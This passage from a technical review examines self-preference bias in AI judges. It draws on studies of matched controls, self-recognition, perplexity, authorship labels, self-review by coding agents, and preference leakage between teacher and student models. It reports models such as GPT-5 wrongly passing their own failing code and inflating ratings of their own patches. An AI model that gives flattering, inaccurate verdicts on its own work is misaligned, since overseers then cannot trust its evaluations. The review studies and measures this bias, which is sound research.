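| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 | 210 |

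Qwen2.5-72B's fall from 54.1% to 20.0% on MATH500 is easy to misread. The judge still votes for its own wrong answers 54.1% of the time. The control accounts for 34.1 points of this, and 20.0 points are left for authorship to explain. (The raw rate is lower than the 86% that Chen, Wei and colleagues found partly because Roytburg and colleagues average voting probabilities instead of counting verdicts.)

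The very small Qwen judge was indeed guessing. It voted for worse answers half the time, whether they were its own or other models'. On the same AlpacaEval data and against the same opponent, the excess was −0.2 points at 0.5 billion parameters, −2.3 at 3 billion, 3.3 at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. The control therefore reverses the earlier conclusion about size, at least within the Qwen family. The excess also rises steadily with size on MMLU, from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 19.3 for the 72-billion-parameter model.

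Raw rates can also lead a developer trying to remove self-preference to start with the wrong judge. On MBPP+, Qwen2.5-3B had the highest raw rate of the eleven judges, 50.1%, but its excess was −0.4 points, so it showed no self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B had a raw rate of only 25.8% but the largest excess, 10.3 points.

### What the 51% and the 89.6% mean

Two figures from this study circulate widely, and the paper words them inconsistently. According to the abstract, only 51% of earlier findings remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which reads as if the surviving half contained nine-tenths of the bias. But in the body of the paper, evaluator uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference, and only 10.4% exceeds the control. In a summary for the conference website, Roytburg and colleagues give the 89.6% a third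 meaning, the share of reported instances that lack the signature of true self-preference.

The detailed results show that the judge favoured its own worse answers by a statistically significant margin in 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and task. Chance alone would produce about three. The 89.6% is the reduction from the raw rate to the excess, averaged across the 50 combinations that don't involve news summaries. It is therefore the share that the control explains away, as in the body of the paper, and not a share of instances.

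It is also an average of percentages, so it overstates the reduction for judges that do favour themselves. A judge with a negative excess counts as a reduction of more than 100% and offsets a judge whose bias survived the control. In the 28 combinations with a significant excess, the control explains about 75% of the raw rate on average. The remaining excess averages 10 percentage points and ranges from 1 to 23. So most of what earlier studies measured was not self-preference, but where self-preference exists, it is large enough to change a close comparison.

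### How good the matching is

The control answer and the judge's answer are alike only in that both are worse than the contestant's. One could contain a small mistake in its last line while the other is nonsense. The problem is most serious for open-ended work, where models produce the labels.

GPT-4's negative results on news summaries may reflect poor matching between its summaries and the controls. GPT-5 supplied the oracle labels, and the control summaries came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, which are newer than GPT-4. GPT-4 may have voted for the controls because they were better than its own summaries, even if GPT-5 ranked both below the contestant's. These results undermine the claim that GPT-4 favoured its own summaries, but they don't show that it was biased against them.

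Roytburg and colleagues checked the matching in several ways. The win rates of the judges and their controls correlated at 0.85, and leaving out controls from the judge's own model family changed little. They also tried two stricter sets of controls on the mathematics, MMLU and coding tasks. One set contained only answers with the same error as the judge's, so the judge saw the same wrong conclusion with different reasoning. The other contained only answers from the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The table shows the average excess for the three judges with the largest values.

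| Judge | All controls | Same error | Two closest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 | 11.8 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 | 13.5 | 2.1 |

The researchers consider the results consistent across strategies. The direction is the same for these three judges, but the size varies by up to a factor of six. With the two closest models, the excess for Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B is within sampling error of zero. For the other eight judges, the excess with same-error controls is zero or negative. The same-error check is the most informative because three judges preferred their own version of a mistake to another model's version of the same mistake.

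Strong judges also make few mistakes, which leaves few cases to measure. Qwen2.5-72B's 20-point excess on MATH500 is based on 20 cases, and the excess ranged from 5 to 39 points depending on the contestant.

A further argument in the paper is weaker. The researchers measured how uncertain each vote was, using Shannon entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that the judge votes for the worse answer. Average entropy was much the same whether the worse answer was the judge's own or another model's (the correlation was 0.85), and the researchers take this as a sign that self-preference doesn't drive the votes. But entropy is the same at p and 1 − p, so a judge that votes for its own worse answer with probability 0.6 and for another model's with probability 0.4 has the same entropy in both cases, despite a 20-point excess of votes for its own.

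### Bias on objective rubrics

Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even when a program could check every rubric item, which should leave little room for it. Some items came from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions such as using no commas. Others came from LiveCodeBench, where each item was a hidden test that the code either passed or failed. The researchers measured how often the judge passed items that a model had actually failed. They then divided the judge's rate for its own outputs by its average rate for outputs from unrelated model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

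On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code on 38% of the tests that the code had failed (128 of 337). The average for unrelated models was 1.9%, a ratio of 20. The ratio was 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3-235B. On IFEval, 11 of 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most of these were statistically indistinguishable from 1. GPT-5's IFEval ratio of 1.47 was based on only seven errors.

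The judges' incompetence could explain part of this. GPT-5's code passed 94% of the tests, so its failures are likely to be subtle, while weaker models fail in more obvious ways. The researchers therefore grouped outputs by how often the 12 judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to zero in the easiest one. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell from 6.0 to 1.1 among the hardest outputs.

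The study's closest thing to a matched control compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B, 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen3-235B, with 209 to 247 tests in each comparison. With ratios this high, GPT-5 must have caught more than four-fifths of the other model's failures, so it wasn't generally unable to judge code on these tests.

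A narrower kind of incompetence remains possible. A model that misread a programming problem when writing the code may misread it the same way when checking the code, and so miss its own mistake without favouring itself as an author. Same-error controls like those Roytburg and colleagues used could test this, but Pombal and colleagues did not include them, and they ran the comparison on shared failures only for GPT-5.

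### Ten points on HealthBench

Pombal and colleagues also measured how much self-preference changes scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with human-written rubric items. Many of these items are subjective, so they used the majority vote of five judges from different families as the oracle labels. For each judge and contestant, they subtracted the panel's score from the judge's, then subtracted the judge's average deviation to remove general leniency.

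By this measure Gemma-3-4B overrated itself by 10.9 points out of 100, GPT-5 by 4.6, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 1.5. Gemma-3-12B underrated itself by 2.1 points, and Llama 4 Maverick was neutral.

The largest of these figures probably overstates self-preference. Six other judges, four of them from other families, also overrated Gemma-3-4B's answers, by 3 to 5 points. Something about the answers evidently leads judge models to score them higher than the panel does, so Gemma's extra leniency towards itself is nearer 6 to 8 points. GPT-5's 4.6 points are more convincing, because no other judge overrated GPT-5 by more than 1.9 points, and most underrated it. On items that GPT-5 and a comparison model had both failed, GPT-5 was also 30% to 46% more likely to pass its own answer. The effect is modest in absolute terms, since across all failed items GPT-5 wrongly passed its own answers 8.3% of the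 time and those of unrelated models 5.4%. Still, an advantage of 4 or 5 points could easily decide which of two leading models ranks higher.

### Answers of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looks at pairs of equally good answers rather than at a judge's mistakes. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality and agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs, many of which were chosen because they were close.

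Each model then judged pairs that contained its own answer, in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. They subtracted a baseline from pairs of other models' answers, in which they designated one answer as the target and counted how often the judge chose it both times:

β = (rate of choosing its own answer) − (rate of choosing the target)

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had a β close to zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest β, at 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229.

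As a separate test of competence, each judge compared 100 pairs of answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Thirteen models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. Six of these favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four disfavoured themselves by more than that, and three did neither. LongCat-Flash-Chat was the most accurate, at 87%, so recognising a good answer evidently doesn't prevent a judge from favouring its own.

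This design rules out the simplest incompetence explanation, which is guessing. A judge that guesses would choose its own answer and the target equally often, so its β would be zero. But the design doesn't show that authorship causes a nonzero β. The baseline can only partly remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it removes them. The target is one of two answers by other models, so the baseline is, on average, half the rate at which the judge chooses the same answer in both orders. It doesn't depend on how attractive the judge's own answers are. If LongCat-Flash-Chat writes in a style that most judges like, it will get a high β even if it would vote the same way for another model's text in that style. Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative β could likewise mean that its answers lack some feature that judges tend to reward. To separate the effect of authorship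 from the answers' general appeal, one would have to show the same pairs to other judges and see whether they prefer the same answers.

These studies suggest that incompetence alone does not explain self-preference. A clear excess remains for three open-weight judges under same-error controls, and for GPT-5 on shared failures. Self-preference also does not seem to be a general property of judge models, since many show none and some are biased against their own output. The newest judges tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and the results give little basis for predicting the bias of an untested model. The studies do not settle why the excess exists. The judge may recognise its own text or simply find it familiar.

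### Whether reasoning reduces the bias

Chen, Wei and colleagues report that having the judge reason step by step before it votes reduces self-preference. On MATH500, the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B preferred its own wrong answer to a correct one fell from 57% to 19%, and Llama-3.3-70B's rate fell from 34% to 21%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a related model that writes long chains of reasoning, did so 18% of the time. The reductions were smaller on MMLU.

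These are raw rates, and reasoning could lower them by making the judge better at finding anyone's mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with matched controls for five judges and concluded that the benefit is inconsistent. Their results for reasoning are somewhat better than this conclusion suggests. Reasoning reduced the excess in 11 of 15 combinations of judge and task, including all five on MMLU, where Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points. But on MATH500 the excess rose for three of the five judges, and Qwen2.5-14B's went from −2.8 to 18.4. The comparison is rough because the results with and without reasoning cover very different numbers of cases.

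They also found much higher raw rates with reasoning than Chen, Wei and colleagues did, such as 47% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500. Different scoring may explain part of the gap. If a judge's vote changes when the answers are swapped, Chen, Wei and colleagues record a tie, which doesn't count as a vote for the judge's own answer, whereas averaging the probabilities counts it as about half a vote.

Models trained to reason at length are not reliably fairer judges. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured a DBG score of 2.6% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B, 4.8% for a reasoning model built on the same base (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B), and 0.6% for another (QwQ-32B). Pombal and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two judges on IFEval. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at default effort to 92% at high effort, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71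 at low effort and 1.60 at high effort, with wide margins of error. A judge's ratio can rise as its accuracy improves if it improves more at catching other models' failures than at catching its own. A developer who wants fewer wrong verdicts therefore has good reason to let the judge reason at length, but shouldn't expect this to remove its self-preference.

Two other remedies have better support, though neither removes the bias. Yang and colleagues had each of four judges with a high β choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices as its verdict. This reduced β by 31.5% on average, and by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat. Asking for an explanation before the verdict, by contrast, sometimes raised β slightly. Pombal and colleagues replaced the single judge with a majority vote of five judges from different families.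 On LiveCodeBench, this cut the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to 4.2. The ratio stayed above 1 partly because the judges tended to pass the same tests that the code had failed, and a majority vote can't correct an error that most judges make.

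## Why a judge might favour its own text

A judge may favour its own text because it recognises the text or finds it familiar, or because the text is labelled with its author or appears in the prompt as the judge's own earlier message. These causes can act together. Labels and conversation history can't explain most of the results above, because the judges in those studies generally compared unlabelled answers in a new prompt. But they matter when a model reviews work it has just done, as coding agents often do.

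### Self-recognition

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that models prefer their own outputs because they recognise them. They use *self-recognition* to mean only the ability to tell one's own text from text by others, and they don't claim that a model has any notion of itself.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised 1,000 articles from each of two news datasets, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Each model was then given one of its own summaries alongside one by another model or a person, and was asked in separate prompts which it had written and which it preferred. The score for each question is the average probability the model gave its own summary across both orders in which the pair was shown, so 0.5 means no recognition or no preference. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4 scored 0.75 for recognition and 0.91 for preference. The other two models were near 0.5 on both.

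The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on a small set of examples. They trained some copies to pick out their own summaries and others to do an unrelated task, such as picking the longer of two summaries. The table shows results for GPT-3.5 fine-tuned and tested on the CNN/DailyMail dataset.

| What GPT-3.5 learned to pick | Recognition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
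| Nothing (no training) | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Its own summary, 10 examples | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Its own summary, 500 examples | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| The more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| The longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| The summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |

As training made a model better at recognising its own text, its preference for that text also rose, even though the training included nothing about preference. The effect carried over to XSum, where recognition rose from 0.54 to 0.76 and preference from 0.58 to 0.79.

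A correlation across fine-tuned models shows that training changes both answers together, but not that recognising a text causes the model to prefer it. The row for length suggests another explanation. The prompts for all these tasks are worded almost identically, and each asks for a "1" or a "2", so the length training may have taught GPT-3.5 to pick the longer summary whatever the question. Recognition training could have raised the preference score in the same way, in which case the correlation would tell us little about an untrained judge.

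Panickssery and colleagues interpret the unrelated tasks differently. They argue that if a model uses length as a cue to recognise itself, length is part of the mechanism rather than a competing explanation. On this account, the length-trained model mistook the longer summary for its own and preferred it for that reason. The table fits both explanations. The results for Llama 2 are less clear. After 500 examples from CNN/DailyMail, its recognition on that dataset rose from 0.51 to 0.59, but its preference stayed at about 0.50.

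A model might also claim a text as its own because it prefers it, rather than prefer it because it recognises it. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) tested ten leading models of the time and found no consistent self-recognition. Given several answers, the models tended to pick the one they considered best, regardless of which model had written it. Panickssery and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning had improved the models' summaries, which could have made them easier to recognise. They found no improvement, as judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries. But a model asked "which did you write?" might still pick the one it likes. The same doubt applies to Pombal and colleagues' finding that self-preference on code is stronger for outputs that the judge recognises as its own.

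Panickssery and colleagues say that their experiments do not prove causation. They may also have overestimated the bias. When Roytburg and colleagues used matched controls, they no longer found that GPT-4 preferred its own news summaries.

### How a model tells its own text apart

Some newer models recognise their own text much better than Llama 2 7B did. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read a one-sentence summary and answer "Me" or "Someone else". The model gave "Me" a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries, and near zero for summaries by people and for famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence.

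To find out what the model responds to, G. had it write in 22 personas, such as a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The same model, back in its default role as the Assistant, then read the results. It claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with a probability of 0.05. Its claims closely followed the *entropy gap*:

ΔH_p = H_Asst(text_p) − H_p(text_p)

H is the model's average uncertainty about the next word as it reads persona p's text, first as the Assistant and then as p. A large gap between the two values means the text is much harder to predict for the Assistant than for the persona that wrote it. Across the 22 personas, the correlation between the gap and the probability of "Me" was −0.81.

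Low uncertainty alone does not lead the model to label a text as its own. Llama reads famous texts with very low uncertainty, presumably because it has memorised them, but it correctly labels them as not its own. It also labels summaries by its base model (the version before chat training) as its own, about as confidently as the summaries it wrote. It therefore seems to detect something closer to whether it could have written a text than whether it did.

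G. also changed the model's claims by shifting its activations along a direction associated with entropy. A strong shift towards low entropy made the model claim to have written almost every summary, including those written by people, and a strong shift the other way made it deny writing almost all of them. The effect came mainly from shifting activations on the part of the prompt before the summary. When G. shifted only the activations on the summary itself, the model claimed less of its own text, whichever direction the shift took. The test used only 40 summaries, and G. did not identify the full mechanism. These experiments also measure recognition, not preference, so they show how a judge could recognise its own text but not whether recognition affects its verdicts.

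### Familiarity

A judge could favour its own text without recognising it as its own. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, and their own writing consists mostly of words they give a high probability. If judges overrate predictable text, whoever wrote it, they will overrate their own.

The usual measure of predictability is *perplexity*. For a text of N words, where p_i is the probability that the model gives to word i after reading the words before it,

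perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words, but this example uses whole words for simplicity. Suppose a model gives the three words of "She felt tired" the probabilities 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the average uncertainty about each word is the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. If "fatigued" replaces "tired" and the model gives it a probability of only 1/250, the product falls to 1/8,000 and the perplexity rises to 20, although the meaning has hardly changed.

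Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this explanation on conversations and human votes from Chatbot Arena. They first measured how often a judge agrees with people who prefer the judge's own answer, and subtracted how often it agrees with people who prefer the other answer. GPT-4 had the largest difference of the eight judges:

1,852/1,960 − 118/278 = 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.520

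This figure overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, so any judge that leans towards the stronger model would show a large difference, whoever wrote the answers.

The perplexity test is more informative. For six open models, including Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, the researchers grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and calculated how often the judge preferred the first answer. Four of the six models favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. The researchers then separated the pairs that contained the judge's own answer from the rest. At a given difference in perplexity, the win rates were similar in both groups for every model except Dolly and StableLM, so authorship seemed to add little to the effect of perplexity.

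This is good evidence that familiarity matters for some weak models of 2023, but Wataoka and colleagues had to leave out GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias, because OpenAI's models did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. They later found that Llama 2 and newer Llama models also favour low-perplexity text more than people do. But the dataset contained no human verdicts on those models' own answers, so they couldn't test whether familiarity explains the models' self-preference. The method is also correlational, and low-perplexity answers may differ from others in length or layout, which also sway judges.

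Some later evidence suggests familiarity isn't the whole explanation. When Pombal and colleagues compared only outputs with low perplexity for the judge, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, though only 1.03 on HealthBench.

Wataoka and colleagues suggest using several judges and giving a judge's vote less weight when an answer is unusually predictable to that judge. They did not test this. The method would need access to each judge's probabilities, and it could also discount good answers that happen to be predictable.

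### Changing the words

If wording reveals the author, changing it should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried this on multiple-choice questions about long passages, where each answer included a choice and a short justification. They focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Recognition and preference had a correlation of 0.63 across five judges in these cases.

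A separate model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The table shows the effect on four further judges.

| Judge | Correct verdicts when its own answer is wrong | Recognition of its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

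The swap helped every judge, but Kimi K2 still chose its own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The swap did not noticeably harm the answers. Thirty annotators found no difference in quality across 2,500 comparisons, and the judges' decisions changed much less when the altered answer was another model's.

Mahbub and Feng conclude that the swap works by reducing recognition. Familiarity explains their results at least as well, because a synonym that the judge would not have chosen also raises perplexity, as "fatigued" did above. Mistral Small rarely recognised its own answers even before the swap, yet it improved the most. In a similar test on code, rewriting Llama-3.3-70B's solutions in a different style raised its accuracy against GPT-3.5 Turbo from 23% to 55%. Its recognition stayed at about 14%, so a fall in recognition can't explain the improvement, although the test had few cases.

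The swap can also make a judge reject its own answer when that answer is right. With these cases included, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3, one of the most biased judges.

Mahbub and Feng tried a more thorough disguise, in which each judge paraphrased the other model's answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style. The judges then recognised their own answers more often, and voted for their own wrong answers more often. This is probably because the two answers still reached different conclusions, so the judge could pick the one it agreed with. It apparently used the same clue to identify its own answer.

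Mahbub and Feng call this cause *shared belief*. No paraphrase that preserves meaning can remove it, and removing it completely would be undesirable because a judge has to use its own beliefs about what is correct. But shared belief isn't the only cause, since for some judges a justification in their own words could outweigh their own conclusion. In a further test, the researchers paired the other model's correct choice with a justification by the judge, and the judge's wrong choice with a justification by the other model. The three stronger judges became more likely to vote for the correct choice.

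### Stated authorship

The effect of labels can be tested without changing the text. In an early test, Panickssery and colleagues added an author's name to each summary. GPT-4's preference for its own XSum summaries was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with the labels swapped, so it mostly followed the label. On CNN/DailyMail, however, swapping the labels only reduced its preference from 0.94 to 0.89.

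Chae, Kim and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026). To avoid differences in writing style, they had ten models choose story ingredients instead of writing text. Each model repeatedly picked 20 items from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

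Without labels, some judges scored their own selections well above the rest, and others scored them well below. The researchers found an average self-preference of 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. This excludes two judges that gave nearly the same scores to everything. The judges differed widely, so the average does not show that each one was unbiased.

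For the labelled test, the researchers paired the judge's selections with other models' selections that the judge had scored about equally. They presented each selection as "your own selection" and, in a separate prompt, as the work of "another language model". Selections scored 0.43 points higher when they were labelled as the judge's own than when they were labelled as another model's. Which model had actually made the selection had no detectable effect. The next table compares labelled scores with the same judge's unlabelled ones.

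| Judge | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Six of the ten judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, raised scores for text labelled as their own and lowered them for text labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for the "own" label, while GPT-5.5 only lowered them for the "another" label. A test that compares "own" labels with no labels would therefore miss GPT-5.5's bias.

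The effect also appeared with full research proposals, but it varied by criterion. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised the novelty score by 0.24 points and the overall score by 0.20 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, so judges evidently don't just add a bonus to every score.

Without labels, no model favoured its own choices, even though each has recognisable habits of selection. Chae and colleagues consider this evidence against familiarity as an explanation. The argument is weak because all the items were written in advance and appeared in random order, so a judge's own selection may be no easier for it to predict than any other. Their experiment does show that believing a text is its own is enough to change a judge's score, but not whether judges form that belief without a label.

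Hiding the author's identity removes the effect of labels, but a great deal of apparent self-preference can remain. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors. The same models then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

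D = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it)

A positive D means a model ranks its own answer closer to first place than the other judges do. D averaged 1.22 places, and all eight models had a positive average. When the researchers revealed the models' names on 200 questions, the bias fell by 0.094 places.

Because D compares verdicts on the same answer, a model gets no credit for writing well. But D can't show whether a model prefers an answer because it wrote it or because the answer suits its taste. A model that favours caution will write cautious answers and rank cautious answers highly, whoever wrote them.

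One possible reason that names did not increase the bias, while Chae and colleagues' labels did, is that a judge does not always connect its own name with itself. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked GPT-4o to match the names "GPT" and "Gemini" with positive and negative words. When they used OpenAI's programming interface and did not tell GPT-4o what it was, it favoured "GPT" in 53% of matches, close to chance. The figure was 94% when they told it that it was ChatGPT, and 0.2% when they told it that it was Gemini. The test measured word associations, not grading, and GPT-4o is now old. Still, the results suggest that a name affects a model's preferences only if the model connects the name with itself. The label "your own selection" makes that connection explicit.

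### Position in the conversation

A conversation can imply authorship without stating it. If a model writes some code and the user then asks how good the code is, the code is already there as the model's own message. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this affects the rating. Models wrote patches for real software problems from a benchmark called SWE-bench, and automatic tests determined which patches worked. The models also rated each patch for correctness in three formats:

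- In a fresh context, the patch appears in the user's message in a new conversation.
- In the previous-turn format, the patch appears as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single message.

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separate working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. For GPT-5's ratings of its own patches, AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, where the model rated the patch in the same message in which it wrote it. Working and failing patches became harder to tell apart because the ratings of failing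 patches rose more.

The inflated ratings seem to depend on both the text's position in the conversation and the judge having written it. AUROC stayed at 0.99 for Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of GPT-5's patches, even when the conversation presented a patch as Claude's own earlier message. This comparison changes the judge as well as the author, but the researchers also tested many other pairs of judge and author, and the inflated ratings were concentrated where the two were the same model.

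Khullar and colleagues infer that the models somehow recognise their own answers. The models may also favour these answers because the text is familiar. G. reports that a model's uncertainty drops sharply while it writes as the Assistant, so its own patch may be especially predictable to it when the patch appears in the Assistant's turn.

Telling the judge who wrote the text had little effect by comparison. Khullar and colleagues had models rate the security risk of patches and varied the stated author. Average scores typically differed by no more than half a point on a 10-point scale. Chae and colleagues found an effect of 0.43 on a 7-point scale, which is not much larger relative to the scale, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

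The remedy is to copy the work into a new conversation and ask for the rating there. In the experiment, this brought AUROC back to 0.99. It takes some extra computing, because the model has to process the material again. An AUROC of 0.99 means that these patches were easy to judge, so the benefit may be smaller for harder ones. A new conversation also can't remove the self-preference that judges show even in new conversations, which includes most of the bias described in the previous section.

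### Separating the causes

When a coding agent reviews a patch it has just written, all of these causes can make it favour the patch. The wording is familiar, the agent probably still agrees with its own solution, and the patch appears in the agent's own turn. Removing labels and starting a new conversation are easy steps that deal with the last cause. Recognition, familiarity and shared belief are harder to separate because they all depend on the text, and most changes to a text affect more than one of them.

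Shared belief is the easiest explanation to control for. Roytburg and colleagues used same-error controls to do this, and three judges still favoured their own version, so the wording or the reasoning must have mattered.

An experiment could build on these controls to separate recognition from familiarity. An outside model would paraphrase both wrong answers many times without changing their conclusions. Researchers would measure each version's perplexity for the judge and, in a separate prompt, the probability that the judge claims to have written it. Some versions should be predictable but disclaimed, as famous texts were for Llama, and others less predictable but claimed. The judge would then choose between each version and the correct answer, without labels and in a fresh context. If familiarity causes the bias, the judge should vote more often for versions with lower perplexity, even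 among those it disclaims. Recognition would instead lead it to vote more often for versions it claims, even among those with equal perplexity.

A judge that claims as its own whatever text it prefers would also produce the second pattern. Ruling this out requires changing the claims without changing the text, and G.'s intervention comes close. G. shifted activations only in the part of the prompt before the summary, which raised the probability that Llama claimed a human-written summary as its own from 0.16 to 0.71. If the same intervention also raised Llama's ratings of those summaries, recognition would be a much more convincing explanation for the preference. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because the intervention acts on a signal related to entropy and might also make the summaries seem more familiar.

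## Judges and contestants that share a maker, data or errors

A developer can avoid direct self-preference by letting a different model do the judging. How much this helps depends on how different the other model really is. A judge can be related to a contestant in three ways:

- They belong to the same *family*, meaning that one developer built both on a similar design and largely the same training data.
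- The contestant learned from text written by the judge or by a relative of the judge.
- They make the same mistakes, for whatever reason.

Some leaderboards leave the judge model out of the ranking to prevent self-preference, but this does not stop the judge from favoring related models that remain.

### Preference leakage

Preference leakage is a judge's bias towards models trained on data that the judge or a related model generated. Li, Sun and colleagues introduced the term in *Preference Leakage* (2025), modelling it on data leakage, in which test questions end up in a model's training data.

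In their main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. A copy trained on GPT-4o's answers is GPT-4o's *student*. Pairs of students then answered the questions in two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three teacher models judged which student had answered better.

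On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o's Mistral student beat Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge, but in only 36.8% when Gemini was. The preference leakage score (PLS) measures how far each teacher's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student:

PLS = ½ × [(W_ii − A_i) / A_i + (W_jj − A_j) / A_j]

Here W_ii is the win rate that judge i gives its own student, and A_i is the average win rate that judges i and j give that student. For GPT-4o's student the average is 45.95%, and for Gemini's it is 54.05%, so

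PLS = ½ × [(55.1 − 45.95) / 45.95 + (63.2 − 54.05) / 54.05] = 18.4%

When the students are about equally good, the score is close to the simple difference between the judges, which here is 55.1 − 36.8 = 18.3 points. Both judges see the same answers, so a difference in quality between the students can't produce a high score by itself. But the score uses no oracle labels and doesn't show which judge is biased. The next table gives the averages for the two benchmarks.

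| Teachers, who also judge | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the high scores involve Gemini. When three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 questions, their verdicts also suggested that Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least. GPT-4o and Llama may still judge unfairly despite the scores near zero. If the two have similar styles, each may favour the other's students as much as its own, and the score wouldn't reflect this.

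Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using Mistral models trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Who wrote the student's training data | PLS |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge, answering the same prompts | 19.3% |
| An earlier student of the judge, answering different prompts | 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's family and series | 8.9% |
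| A model from the judge's family but a different series | 2.8% |

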